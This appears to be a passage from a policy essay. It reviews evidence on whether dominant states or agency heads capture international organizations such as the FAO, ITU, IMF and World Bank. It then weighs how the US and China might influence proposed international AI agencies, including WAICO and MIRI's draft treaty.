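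They found no significant change in either group, whether they defined China's partners as the closest tenth, quarter or half of countries. The result was the same when they defined closeness by trade agreements, investment treaties or attendance at China's Belt and Road Forum. Heads from other countries did not shift projects either.

The appendix gives a more modest picture of the data. It lists ten agencies, and none of their records starts before 2009.

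| Agency | Projects | Years of data | Years with a Chinese head | Average share to China's partners | Average share to US partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAO | 933 | 2010–2022 | 2019–2022 | 30% | 5% |
| ICAO | 581 | 2009–2020 | 2015–2020 | 28% | 3% |
| ITU | 803 | 2009–2022 | 2015–2022 | 33% | 6% |
| UNIDO | 537 | 2009–2022 | 2013–2021 | 36% | 6% |
| International Maritime Organization | 3,180 | 2010–2020 | None | 27% | 23% |

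These averages alone don't show that Chinese heads deprive American partners of projects. The averages include the years before the Chinese heads arrived, and these agencies work mostly in poor countries, which tend to vote with China. Arias and Hulvey were right to compare each agency with itself over time.

Their test could still have missed a moderate effect, because only four agencies changed to a Chinese head. The scale on the graph of their main results runs from 40 fewer projects a year to 60 more, although ICAO averaged only 57 projects a year in total. Their test for effects that last after a Chinese head leaves is even weaker, because only UNIDO had replaced its Chinese head by the end of the study period. That test therefore adds only one year of data from one agency.

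Project counts also leave out what the projects did and the standards that the ITU and ICAO set. Arias and Hulvey acknowledge that Chinese influence over how Taiwan is treated would not show up in such data.

The two researchers have published more than one version of this work, and the versions are not independent evidence. A workshop summary covering the same 12,481 projects also mentions ethnographic fieldwork at the ITU and a public survey in the United States and Brazil. But the 2024 paper reports surveys in France and Brazil and gives no separate findings from the fieldwork. Arias (2025) announced a journal article with Hulvey on why China seeks to lead UN agencies.

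### An experiment with agency staff

A head can also influence projects indirectly if staff act on their guesses about what the head wants. Arias and Hulvey tested this with 200 UN agency employees recruited through LinkedIn. They told each participant, at random, that the agency's head was Chinese, American or Swiss. The participants then chose between invented projects, shown in pairs, that differed in region, subject, priority, partner organization and the political freedom of the receiving country.

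Staff did not choose significantly more projects in Asia, in less free countries, or in partnership with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, as would be expected if they wanted to please a Chinese head. They also made nearly the same choices whether they had read that the agency was cooperating with that bank or with the World Bank, a detail meant to openly signal the head's priorities. They cared most about whether a project had high priority.

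The experiment was small for the question it tested. The paper reports 3,214 "choice tasks", but 200 people who each saw at most ten pairs of projects could make no more than 2,000 choices. The figure must therefore count projects, two per choice, which means about 1,600 choices. Dividing the 3,214 projects by the head's nationality (three options) and the project's region (also three) leaves roughly 360 in each group, such as Asian projects under a Chinese head. The margin of error on the difference between two groups of that size is about 7 percentage points. If a Chinese head had raised the rate at which staff chose Asian projects from 50 to 55 percent, the experiment would probably have missed it.

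The participants also risked nothing, whereas at a real agency the head may decide on a promotion or the renewal of a contract. Real staff also know much more about the head than a nationality. And people who pride themselves on their independence may not admit, even anonymously, that they would give in to a superior. The finding is good evidence against a strong reflex to favour the head's country, but much weaker evidence about how staff behave after several years under a head with known views.

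### What the home state gains in reputation

If heads cannot redirect projects, governments need another reason to campaign for the post, and Arias and Hulvey suggest that reason is reputation. They surveyed 533 people in Brazil and 537 in France, who read a short article about a Chinese, American or Swiss official winning the leadership of a UN agency.

French respondents who read about the Chinese official trusted China about six percentage points more than those who read about the Swiss one, and were about six points more likely to see opportunities for cooperation with China. In Brazil, only one of seven measures changed significantly. Brazilians' preference between China and the United States as the most powerful country in ten years moved seven points towards China. If the seven measures were independent, at least one such result would occur by luck about 30 percent of the time. An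 American victory did not improve the reputation of the United States.

The UN's perceived legitimacy, an index that includes trust and confidence, was nine points lower when the winner was Chinese and about five points lower when American. The respondents had read nothing about how either official behaved, so they were reacting to nationality alone. If other publics react the same way, a great power that wins the post reduces trust in the agency before its national has done anything.

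The gain for China may not last outside a survey. Few people know who runs the FAO, and the respondents had to look at the article for at least 15 seconds before answering. *How China's Multilateral Engagement Shapes Threat Perception Amid Rising Authoritarianism* (Han, Han and Zhang, 2025) found that Americans thought China less threatening after reading about its contributions to international organizations, but the effect disappeared when they also saw a video clip about China's authoritarianism. Voters normally get both kinds of news. There is also no direct evidence that Chinese officials campaign for these posts mainly to improve China's image.

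### The wording of agency reports

In a 2021 conference paper, Lam and Fung found more influence when they looked at language. They compared the annual reports of 54 UN departments and agencies with Chinese government documents, including speeches by Xi Jinping. They searched the reports for phrases that Beijing promotes, such as "belt and road", "win-win" and "community of common destiny", and for the individual words in those phrases.

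An agency's leadership counted as more "China-friendly" when the home countries of its senior officials voted more like China in the General Assembly. A rise of one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) in this measure was associated with 23.0 percent more use of the Chinese phrases and 24.4 percent more use of the individual words. The reports repeated the same phrases more often rather than using a wider range of them.

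Lam and Fung also studied meaning with word embeddings, a method that infers what a word means from the words that usually appear near it. Beijing may use "cooperation", for example, in contexts where a Western diplomat would not. When the leadership's voting affinity with China rose by three standard deviations, the gap between the agency's usage and Beijing's shrank by 6.56 percent, a small change for such a large difference in leadership. The estimate falls to about 3 percent without a control for how closely the leaders' countries vote with the United States.

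These results conflict less with Arias and Hulvey's than they seem to. Lam and Fung measured the voting records of many officials' home countries, so a high score does not mean that the head is Chinese. Their analysis of meaning allows for differences between words and between years, but not for permanent differences between agencies. An agency that works on development may have leaders from developing countries and write often about "mutual benefit" for reasons unrelated to Beijing. Developing countries used such language at the UN long before Xi came to power. To show that leadership changes language, researchers would need to compare the same agency's language before and after its leaders changed.

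"Belt and road" is a better marker of Chinese influence than "mutual benefit", since nobody else would have coined it. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, found that Western slogans had less influence at the UN than the Belt and Road Initiative, and that the EU's rival programme, the Global Gateway, had almost none. But it judged that China's influence there did not seem to be growing as fast as its economic power. Fung and Lam's 2022 Lowy Institute review, *Mixed success for China in United Nations influence efforts*, examined China's funding, staffing, voting and language at the UN and concluded that China did not yet have the influence it wanted.

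Even a real change in wording would be a small gain by the tests of capture. An American diplomat argued in 2018 that "feel good" language about mutually beneficial cooperation serves autocratic states at the expense of human rights. The wording could matter if governments later cite it to weaken an agency's human rights work, but Lam and Fung did not test whether agencies that adopted it also changed what they did.

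### Loans and the friends of the United States

The United States has influence at the IMF and the World Bank without having to win an election, so researchers have asked whether governments friendly to Washington get easier terms from them.

In *Independent Actor or Agent?* (2007), Axel Dreher and Nathan Jensen studied the conditions that the IMF attached to its loans, using 206 letters of intent from 38 countries between 1997 and 2003. In these letters, borrowing governments set out the policies they promise to follow. Governments that voted with the United States in the General Assembly received fewer conditions, especially before elections. So did governments that voted with other members of the G7.

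Governments that vote with the United States may need fewer IMF conditions because they have already privatized state companies or cut their deficits. A borrower may also vote with the United States after receiving a loan, to repay the favour. And a simple count of conditions gives the same weight to publishing a budget on time as to closing a hundred state factories.

Studies of the UN Security Council avoid part of this problem. Ten of its members are elected for two years, and a country's turn often depends on rotation within its region. Its votes become more valuable to the United States when it joins and lose that value when it leaves, though its economy may hardly have changed. In *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2015), Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland studied up to 314 IMF arrangements with 101 countries. They found that arrangements with governments on the Council had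 about 30 percent fewer conditions, or about 14 on a loan that would normally carry 20.

The same three researchers had found in 2009 that temporary members of the Council also received more World Bank projects, although their loans were no larger. This suggests that the favour has limits, or that adding a project is easier than enlarging a loan. Countries still choose whether to run for a seat, and a government on the Council may simply have better diplomats, which could also explain the extra projects. The results also can't show which large shareholders wanted the favour, because France, Britain and Japan care about Security Council votes too.

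In *With a little help from my friends* (2016), Erasmus Kersting and Christopher Kilby found that World Bank project loans paid out faster to governments aligned with the United States. Before competitive elections, payments sped up for aligned governments and slowed down for the rest. This is hard to explain as good lending practice, since an approaching election does not make roads more urgent only in aligned countries. Aligned governments might work harder to finish their paperwork before an election, but unaligned governments would have the same reason to hurry. Because the Bank has already agreed to lend the money, paying it out sooner may help a candidate without increasing the loan.

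### Staff who anticipate what Washington wants

These patterns can arise without an order from Washington. *Pleasing the Principal* (2021), by Richard Clark and Lindsay Dolan, found that the World Bank required fewer reforms, on fewer and less sensitive subjects, from borrowers that voted with the United States.

Clark and Dolan then looked for evidence that borrowers were trading votes for active American help, but found none. They proposed instead that staff design loans to suit American preferences, perhaps without noticing. A loan officer whose proposals meet opposition at the board loses time and perhaps a promotion. Doing what a powerful party would want before being asked is called anticipatory compliance.

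The main weakness of their argument is that it works by elimination. A telephone call from the US Treasury would leave no trace in a database of loan conditions, so the absence of visible bargaining is limited evidence that no bargaining took place. Staff may also favour the same countries as Washington because they learned the same economics. In that case they would be following their own judgment, and their loans would not change if the American position did.

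Periods when American priorities changed could help to separate these explanations. Liu (2026) collected 630,500 job postings from 234 international organizations between 2007 and 2024 and studied how the organizations responded as climate change and artificial intelligence became more prominent. The organizations expanded into these subjects only when their most powerful member state prioritized them, and contracted when it lost interest. This is hard to explain if staff simply follow their own convictions, which would not normally change with a foreign election. But an organization may also cut its climate staff because the donor has stopped paying for them, whether or not anyone wants to please the donor. Job postings also show only what an organization planned to do, which it may not have done.

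Individual staff could also favour their own countries, whatever the dominant state wants. In *Divided loyalties*, Heinzel (2021) examined more than 50,000 contracts from World Bank projects supervised by 864 staff members, some of them working in their home countries. Local companies won more contracts when the supervisor was a compatriot, but procedures that shut out competitors, a common warning sign of corruption, were also rarer. Heinzel concluded that the supervisors were using their local knowledge to help suppliers compete, which the Bank encourages. A supervisor might still tailor an open tender to a friend's company, so open procedures are reassuring but not conclusive. This is another reason not to assume that officials' nationality determines how they use their discretion.

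### What the experiment and the lending data can prove

In an experiment with staff, the researcher decides at random what each participant reads. If those who read about a Chinese head had chosen differently, the cause would have to be the nationality, apart from chance. The participants' choices are hypothetical, however. Lending data record real decisions, but friendship with the United States is not assigned at random, so researchers have to rule out other explanations one at a time. Security Council seats and election dates bring the lending studies closer to an experiment, because they change a borrower's political value for reasons that have little to do with its need for a loan.

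Arias and Hulvey's experiment does not refute Clark and Dolan, although both concern "pleasing the principal". Clark and Dolan's principal is a state that holds votes and supplies money, while participants in the experiment learned only the nationality of an executive head. Staff could ignore the head's nationality and still care a great deal about what the largest shareholder wants. A direct test would give World Bank staff the same project and tell some of them that the United States was likely to oppose it.

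### Is the dominant state's influence larger?

In published estimates, the dominant state has a greater effect than the agency's head. Countries politically important to the IMF's major shareholders received about 30 percent fewer loan conditions. Having a Chinese head made no detectable difference to the share of projects that went to China's partners. A head's nationality has its clearest effect on hiring, at about 4 percent a year.

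The two sets of numbers are not properly comparable, though, because the first covers conditions in loan agreements and the second covers technical projects at agencies that mostly do not lend. The lending studies also cover hundreds of loans to dozens of countries, so they can detect smaller effects than a study of four Chinese-led agencies can. A finding of "no detectable difference" at the FAO could therefore miss an effect that researchers would easily have found at the IMF.

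The World Bank also can't show whether the head or the dominant state matters more. If it favours friends of the United States, its American president, the votes and the staff could each be responsible. The IMF is more informative because its heads have been European. Governments friendly to the United States still had fewer loan conditions there, which is good evidence that a dominant state can get favours without holding the top post. But Dreher and Jensen found the same advantage for governments that voted with other G7 members, including the European ones, so a European head may have helped Europe's friends too.

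A post can matter more when a government holds it directly. Allison Carnegie and Nikolay Marinov (2017), cited by Arias and Hulvey, found that former colonies received more aid when their former colonizer held the presidency of the Council of the EU. The presidency rotates on a fixed schedule, so a country's turn does not depend on what its former colonies need at the time. Unlike the head of a specialized agency, however, the government holding the presidency has no duty to ignore its own interests.

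The Inter-American Development Bank may offer the fairest comparison. The United States is its largest shareholder, with about 30 percent of the votes, but by custom its president came from Latin America until 2020, when the members elected Mauricio Claver-Carone, an American. They dismissed him in 2022 after an ethics investigation. Researchers could compare the terms that governments friendly to Washington received before, during and after his presidency, because the American share of the votes stayed the same. Any extra advantage under him would be an estimate of what an American head adds to American dominance, though the pandemic disrupted lending for much of his term and would make a small effect hard to detect.

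## Would a single AI agency be captured in the same way?

Governments friendly to the United States got easier IMF loans even though a European led the fund, which suggests that the balance of power among members can matter more than who leads. That balance is unusual in advanced AI, because the United States and China hold most of the capability and neither trusts the other to judge its work. How far either could control a central AI agency would depend partly on who chose its head and staff, and several of the proposals leave that open.

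### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

One new intergovernmental organization for AI already exists on paper. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will be based in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). China had proposed it a year earlier. The founding members include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, South Africa and Ethiopia. CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) describes the signatories as countries of the Global South, which is roughly right, though Russia, Belarus and Serbia also signed. No G7 or EU country signed, as The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* points out.

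WAICO operates outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global (2026), but UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as calling WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi Jinping proposed in 2023.

Eight more states joined soon afterwards, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, and by November there were 38. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to the text of its decision, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first member to do so. Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November, according to Vesti, a Russian state broadcaster. The Russian business site Klerk.ru reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but Russia's own decree took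 effect that day, so the site may have confused the two dates.

China is the depositary, meaning it keeps the treaty and receives the other members' notices of acceptance. The role is clerical and gives China no extra votes.

The rules on leadership are less clear. WAICO's Council of members makes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a summary by the European standards bodies' office in China. When SESEC wrote this, WAICO was "still finalizing its leadership and governance". Neither SESEC's summary nor the Chinese ministry's account of the signing gives a voting rule. Members have since held a first summit in Beijing, where Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. WAICO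 does not seem to have announced a head by early December 2026.

If the members have equal votes and choose the head by simple majority, a candidate would need 20 of the 38 votes. Fang Liu needed 19 to win the ICAO post in 2015. If the members decide by consensus, any of them could block a candidate, and China would have no more formal power than Lesotho. But China proposed the organization, hosts it, and has things the other members want. Caixin Global reports that Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. These are Chinese programmes, so Beijing can decide who benefits from them whoever runs the Secretariat.

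Chinese technology helps Beijing in another way. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that few governments would listen to Beijing on AI governance if Chinese companies did not make impressive models. Just before the Shanghai conference, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

None of this would be capture in the sense used for the UN agencies, as long as most members want what WAICO does. Its stated priorities are to train people, match countries that need AI with suppliers, and support the UN's work on the subject. A member that joined to get affordable Chinese models, and got them, has what it wanted. WAICO would be captured if, for example, it adopted Chinese technical standards that most members had opposed. SESEC treats that possibility as an open question.

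### Designs for an agency with powers to inspect or license

WAICO has no announced power to inspect anyone. Proposals for an agency that could stop a dangerous project come mostly from outside government, and they give the leading states much more control.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to be extremely dangerous, published the most detailed proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, a count of calculations). Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 powerful AI chips, worth about $500,000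 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

An Executive Council would govern this agreement, starting with two members, the United States and China. Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so that members can change the rules quickly, though they expect it to admit other states with power over AI development. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks on compliance. With two states in charge, neither could install a head whom the other rejected, and the post would stay empty until they agreed.

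Another draft treaty for a halt on superintelligence has more conventional rules. Each party would have one vote in a conference. A council of 15 would include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, who would always have seats but no veto, and ten members elected by the conference. The council would appoint the Director-General by a two-thirds majority for a four-year term, renewable once, and could recall them by the same majority.

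The IAEA is the usual model for such an agency. OpenAI's leaders wrote in 2023 that the world would probably need something like it for superintelligence, and Guterres has welcomed the idea. Under the IAEA's statute, the Board of Governors appoints the Director General for four years with the approval of the General Conference, where all members sit. The Board has 35 members, and a candidate needs two-thirds of the votes cast. In July 2009, Yukiya Amano won 23 votes to 11, with one abstention. If the member that abstained had voted against him, he would have fallen short with 66 percent.

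The IAEA's Board also combines power and election. Each year the outgoing Board designates 13 members, most of them because they are advanced in nuclear technology. The General Conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms, half of them each year. If an AI agency copied this rule, the United States and China would keep their seats for as long as they stayed ahead in AI. The IAEA's Director General appoints the staff, and the statute puts competence first. It also asks for "due regard" to members' contributions and to geography, so a large contributor already has a legal argument for more posts.

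In 2026, OpenAI executives proposed an international forum led by the United States. That phrase doesn't specify who would run the office. Washington could name the head, as it does in effect at the World Bank, or it could chair the meetings and let a multinational secretariat do the work. China would have little reason to accept the forum's rulings under either arrangement.

The UN already has a weaker arrangement for AI than a single agency. In 2025 the General Assembly created a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the Assembly's president names two ambassadors as co-chairs to prepare it. For the May 2027 session they are the envoys of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026). It would be hard for a country to capture the Dialogue through this job, because the co-chairs run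 a two-day meeting and have no agency staff to appoint.

The voting rules determine whether either leading state could block a head it disliked. The figures below assume that every member votes. The WAICO row also assumes equal votes and a simple majority.

| Design | Voters | Votes to appoint a head | Votes to block one | Can the United States or China block alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's council at the start | 2 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
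| Draft treaty with a council of 15 | 15 | 10 | 6 | No |
| Agency on the IAEA model | 35 | 24 | 12 | No |
| WAICO | 38 | 20 | 19 | No; the United States is not a member |

### The head's election

Governments campaigned for their own candidates at the FAO, but in an AI agency that included both the United States and China, each would probably care more about keeping out the other's national than installing its own. Either could also make the agency nearly useless by refusing to join, because the agency could then not inspect a large part of what it was meant to. An American or Chinese head would therefore be unlikely, and putting a national in the top post would be a weaker route to control than at the FAO.

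In 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union argued over who should run the international inspection system for a proposed ban on nuclear tests. The plan called for one neutral administrator. In March the Soviet delegate demanded three instead, one from each side and one neutral, who would have to act unanimously. The Americans and British refused because any one of the three could have stopped an inspection. The ban that all three governments signed in 1963 had no inspection agency and left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect. Disagreement over the number of inspections mattered at least as much to that outcome, but the dispute shows that rivals may see even a neutral head as a threat.

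Even a dominant state can fail to get its way when it has no veto. In 2005 the United States tried to stop the IAEA from giving its Egyptian head, Mohamed ElBaradei, a third term. He had publicly doubted American claims about Iraq's nuclear programme before the war. The United States found too little support and dropped its opposition, and the Board reappointed him by consensus.

Small states' votes would matter less than they do at the FAO. With a council of two, there would be no other votes to buy. With a council of 15, states would first compete for the ten elected seats, as they did at ICAO when Russia lost its place. A state that could count on five others could block any candidate for head.

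A great power would find the post harder to win but would gain more from it. Under the draft treaty with 15 council seats, the Director-General could change the limits on training immediately if delay posed a security risk, and the change would last 30 days without the council's approval. No head of the FAO or ITU has comparable power over a member's industry. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would need about six months to catch up during an American pause. If a biased agency delayed one American licence by three months, it would use up half of that lead. By contrast, a favour at UNIDO might move a training project from one country to another, and the country that lost it could apply again the next year.

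The definition of capture used for the UN agencies requires it to last. But one well-timed partisan decision by a licensing agency could do as much damage as years of favouritism at an agency that runs aid projects.

### Staff and money

Governments could probably gain more influence through staff at an AI agency than they do at the UN agencies. An AI inspectorate would need people who understand the most advanced systems, and most of them have worked for companies or universities in the United States or China. Those companies also pay several times what the UN does. The agency would therefore have a reason to borrow experts whose governments kept paying them, as the IAEA does with what it calls "cost-free experts".

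The UN's weapons inspections in Iraq show the danger of relying on staff lent by governments. UNSCOM, the inspection body that the Security Council set up in 1991, depended on such staff. In early 1999, when UNSCOM had an Australian head, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used its inspection teams to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces. The Council soon replaced UNSCOM with a new body whose inspectors were on the UN payroll. Paying staff directly is a sensible remedy, but it would be expensive for an AI agency.

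An inspector could also take more from an AI company than from a uranium plant, because trained models are files and a copy is as useful as the original. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification risks leaking sensitive information. Each leading state would therefore worry about the other's nationals on the staff, even junior ones, and would have a strong reason to get its own nationals hired.

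States can protect themselves by refusing inspectors, but this works badly too. Under the IAEA's standard agreements, a government may object to particular inspectors, and in 2023 Iran barred several of the most experienced ones. If the United States and China each refused the other's nationals, an AI agency would lose many of the people best able to inspect. The remaining inspectors would need training, and whoever supplied it would have influence. The US Los Alamos laboratory has trained IAEA inspectors since 1980, although no American has led the IAEA since 1961.

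Money is a weaker route to control in one respect, because inspections are cheap compared with building advanced AI. Many middle-sized economies could together fund an inspectorate if they wanted one. The United States pays 22 percent of dues on the UN scale. If it left, the other members would each have to pay about 28 percent more to maintain the budget. If China left as well, they would have to pay about 72 percent more, which would be difficult but possible for a small budget.

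Their departure would still wreck the agency, because it could no longer inspect them. This is the structural power that Stone describes, and it lets both states bargain over the rules without withholding any dues. Weaker states lack this power, because the agency loses little when a country with no advanced AI projects leaves.

Licence fees would not solve the problem for an AI agency as patent fees have for WIPO, where applicants from many countries pay them. A few companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, would pay most of the licence fees, and they would have many reasons to complain about strict inspectors. Assessed contributions would be safer. The draft treaty with 15 council seats uses them for the regular budget and invites voluntary contributions for AI safety research and aid to poorer members. This keeps earmarked money out of inspections, though a donor could still use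 the aid to win votes for a council seat.

### The host country and control of information

The host government decides who can enter the country. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, and the General Assembly moved a session to Geneva so that he could speak. In 2025 the United States refused Mahmoud Abbas a visa, and he addressed the Assembly by video. Romania refused visas to some Russian delegates in the year of the ITU vote. These were disputes over meetings, and governments found ways around them. But an AI agency would keep confidential reports and perhaps test copies of models on its computers, and the host could watch its staff, communications and suppliers.

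Host influence would therefore be stronger than at the FAO, and strongest if the host were one of the two leading AI states. But a neutral host would not make an agency secure. The IAEA is in neutral Austria, yet the Washington Post reported in 2004 that the United States had intercepted ElBaradei's phone calls with Iranian diplomats. The 2016 hack of ICAO happened in Canada. WAICO's headquarters in Shanghai is less of a concern while the organization mainly trains people, but the location would be a serious obstacle if members ever wanted WAICO to inspect American companies. Kazakhstan has offered to host a regional office, which would spread the jobs but not move the files.

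The two leading states would probably have most influence through their control of information. In the model by Malis and colleagues, members rely on the agency's estimate when its staff are expert. An AI agency's staff would struggle to know more than the companies they inspect, because the technology changes quickly and much of the relevant knowledge is secret. The agency would therefore depend on what governments and companies chose to tell it. The IAEA has had this problem with Iran, because much of the evidence about suspected weapons work came from member states' intelligence services and outsiders could not easily check it.

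MIRI's design addresses part of this problem by letting the United States and China each verify compliance with their own intelligence and inspections. If the agency wrongly cleared a Chinese project, Washington might find out. A loyal agency head is therefore less valuable to either power, as Johns's model suggests, because it is hard to distort a message that the rival can check.

Other countries would have no such protection. Norway or Kenya could not independently verify a data centre in Texas or Guizhou, so they would have to trust the agency or one of the two great powers. The two powers might also agree to raise the training limit for their own approved laboratories and keep it low for everyone else. Neither would have captured the agency alone, but its decisions would serve the two of them against the wishes of most members. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement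 would create some "pathways for authoritarian risk", though they think the present course is riskier.

Joint American and Chinese control of an AI agency is easier to imagine than control by either country alone, but the UN records contain little evidence about it. The closest parallel is the agreement between the United States and Europe to divide the leadership of the IMF and the World Bank, but they were allies and had two posts to share. Rivals would find such a bargain harder to keep, and either might denounce it to win support from the states left out.

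### One agency or several

Some people conclude that the world should not create a single AI agency. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), by Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, examines the choice using the history of international rules on trade, the environment and other subjects. Most of its arguments bear on capture by one state, though that is not its main subject.

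Two arguments for a single agency are political power and efficiency. A central body can carry more weight against other institutions, as the World Trade Organization has done against separate environmental treaties. It also saves governments from paying for many secretariats and sending delegates to many meetings, which helps poor countries most. If three agencies each hold ten meetings a year, a foreign ministry with two AI specialists will miss many that a large ministry can attend. A single well-designed agency may also stop governments from choosing whichever body is most lenient, which political scientists call forum shopping.

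Cihon, Maas and Kemp warn that a central body can be slow and brittle. Members may take years to agree on rules for a technology that changes in months, and if the body fails there is nothing to replace it. Strict rules also put states off joining, while rules that everyone accepts are usually weak. They conclude that a good central agency would be better than a scattered system, but getting stuck with a bad one could be worse. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, take from their work that competing bodies also have benefits, because they can experiment and adapt.

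One argument for having several AI agencies is that a state would have to capture several bodies instead of one. Suppose a powerful state has a 20 percent chance of capturing each agency, independent of the others. With three agencies, it has a less than 1 percent chance of capturing all of them but a 49 percent chance of capturing at least one.

Which figure matters depends on how the agencies share the work. If an AI developer needs approval from all three, the powerful state would have to capture all of them to get a dangerous project through, but only one to block a rival's project. If the developer needs only one approval, capturing a single agency is enough to get a dangerous project through. With one agency, both risks are 20 percent. So having several agencies reduces the risk of wrongful approvals only if each can reject a project, and governments would then have to accept more wrongful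 refusals.

The chances of capturing each agency are not independent either. The same government would use the same money and diplomats in all three, and a success in one would help it in the next. Chinese nationals led four UN agencies in early 2020, though China did not control them. If capturing one agency always meant capturing the rest, having three would protect no better than having one.

A dominant state can also choose which organization to work through, or found its own, as China did with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. Guey and colleagues interpret WAICO in the same way, using a theory in which dissatisfied states build new institutions to challenge the rules of older ones. They compared 15 AI agreements and institutions and found that none of the formal multilateral bodies had open membership, a focus on development and no test of political values. Western-led bodies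 like the Global Partnership on AI require members to share values such as democracy and human rights. This gave China an opening, and WAICO offered an alternative to many governments that could not or would not join the Western groups.

UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reports that observers see Pax Silica, an American initiative to protect AI and chip supply chains from China, as WAICO's competitor. In the same week, China's ambassador invited the United States to join WAICO. Beijing probably risked nothing by asking, since American acceptance seemed very unlikely. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, compares the contest to the Cold War rivalry with the Soviet Union and considers setting the world's rules for AI a considerable prize.

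Competition between bodies has some advantages for smaller states. Brazil and Serbia signed the agreement in Shanghai and also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, so they can compare what each side offers. For training courses, advice and cheap computing power, this is probably better for them than having a single agency. In licensing, the same choice would be harmful because developers would pick a weak regulator, and some governments might compete to offer weak regulation to attract their business.

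It would be reasonable to have several bodies for technical help but one agreed set of limits for the most dangerous projects. Two or more inspectorates could check compliance with those limits, as the United States and China would under MIRI's plan. But both countries would have to accept the same limits, and neither WAICO nor a US-led forum requires the other side to do so.

### How well the safeguards work

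A secret ballot helps when there are many voters, because a buyer who cannot check the votes needs many more promises. But the case for it rests mostly on this reasoning rather than on evidence, since the one known breach at the FAO in 2019 did not show how often delegates obey outside pressure. A secret ballot also does not stop a government from paying a candidate to withdraw.

A secret ballot protects very little in a small council. If a candidate gets all 15 votes in a council of 15 states, everyone knows how everyone voted, so secrecy would help there only if the votes were divided. It would not help at all in MIRI's initial council, where each of the two voters could work out the other's vote from the result.

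A leader limited to a single term doesn't need to please governments to win a second. Without that limit, Qu Dongyu put off an inspection of the FAO until after his re-election. In 1996 the United States vetoed a second term for the UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, although the other 14 members of the Security Council supported him. Every later Secretary-General has known that a single veto can block re-election.

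Researchers have better evidence from judges. In a 2008 article, the political scientist Erik Voeten studied dissenting opinions at the European Court of Human Rights, where judges then served renewable terms. He found some evidence that judges with insecure careers were more likely to side with their own government when it was a party to the case. Judges there now serve a single nine-year term. The result supports a single term for agency heads only indirectly, because judges decide disputes and have much less to do with staff and money.

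The head may also be thinking about the next job. Rafael Grossi ran for UN Secretary-General in 2026 while still heading the IAEA, and any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto him. Barring heads from other international posts for some years after they leave might help, though it could put off good candidates. A long single term also keeps a bad head in office longer. Members would want a way to remove the head, but José Bustani's dismissal from the OPCW shows that a great power can use it against a head who is merely inconvenient. Requiring a two-thirds vote of all members, not just of those voting, would have protected him.

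Open vetting has the weakest record of preventing control by a dominant state. The World Bank adopted published criteria and interviews in 2011, and American nominees have won every time since. In 2016 the UN held public hearings for Secretary-General candidates, and delegates thought António Guterres did well in them. He might have won anyway, because the Security Council still made its choice in private. Hearings help expose weak candidates and conflicts of interest. Candidates to lead an AI agency should at least have to disclose their shares in AI companies and their past work for them. But a hearing can't reveal promises a candidate makes afterward, such as the private assurances Amano gave the American ambassador three months after the Board elected him.

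Limits on nationality are easy to enforce and would address the most obvious fear, that a leading AI state would have its own national in charge. By custom, the UN Secretary-General never comes from one of the five permanent members of the Security Council. The first head of the IAEA was a former American congressman, but all five since then have come from countries without nuclear weapons. An AI agency could similarly bar nationals of the two leading AI states from the top post. The studies of UN hiring suggest that agency heads modestly favour their compatriots, so the bar would also keep those two states from gaining that advantage.

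An agency head's nationality is a poor guide to whose interests they will serve. Yukiya Amano, who led the International Atomic Energy Agency, was Japanese and promised to support American positions. A government can also sponsor a candidate from another country, as the United States probably did with Singapore's Daren Tang at the World Intellectual Property Organization. Michael Lodge, a British lawyer, lost to a Brazilian candidate in 2024 when he sought a third term as head of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor. Kiribati, a small Pacific state that had sponsored a mining company, had nominated him.

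Limits on nationality can also apply to experts below the top leadership. General Assembly resolution 79/325 set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI with no more than two members from any one country, so the United States and China can each hold at most 5 percent of the seats. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The limit is fine for a panel that writes reports, but an inspectorate with the same limit would struggle to find enough qualified people, and the United States would have to let those inspectors into its laboratories despite its objection.

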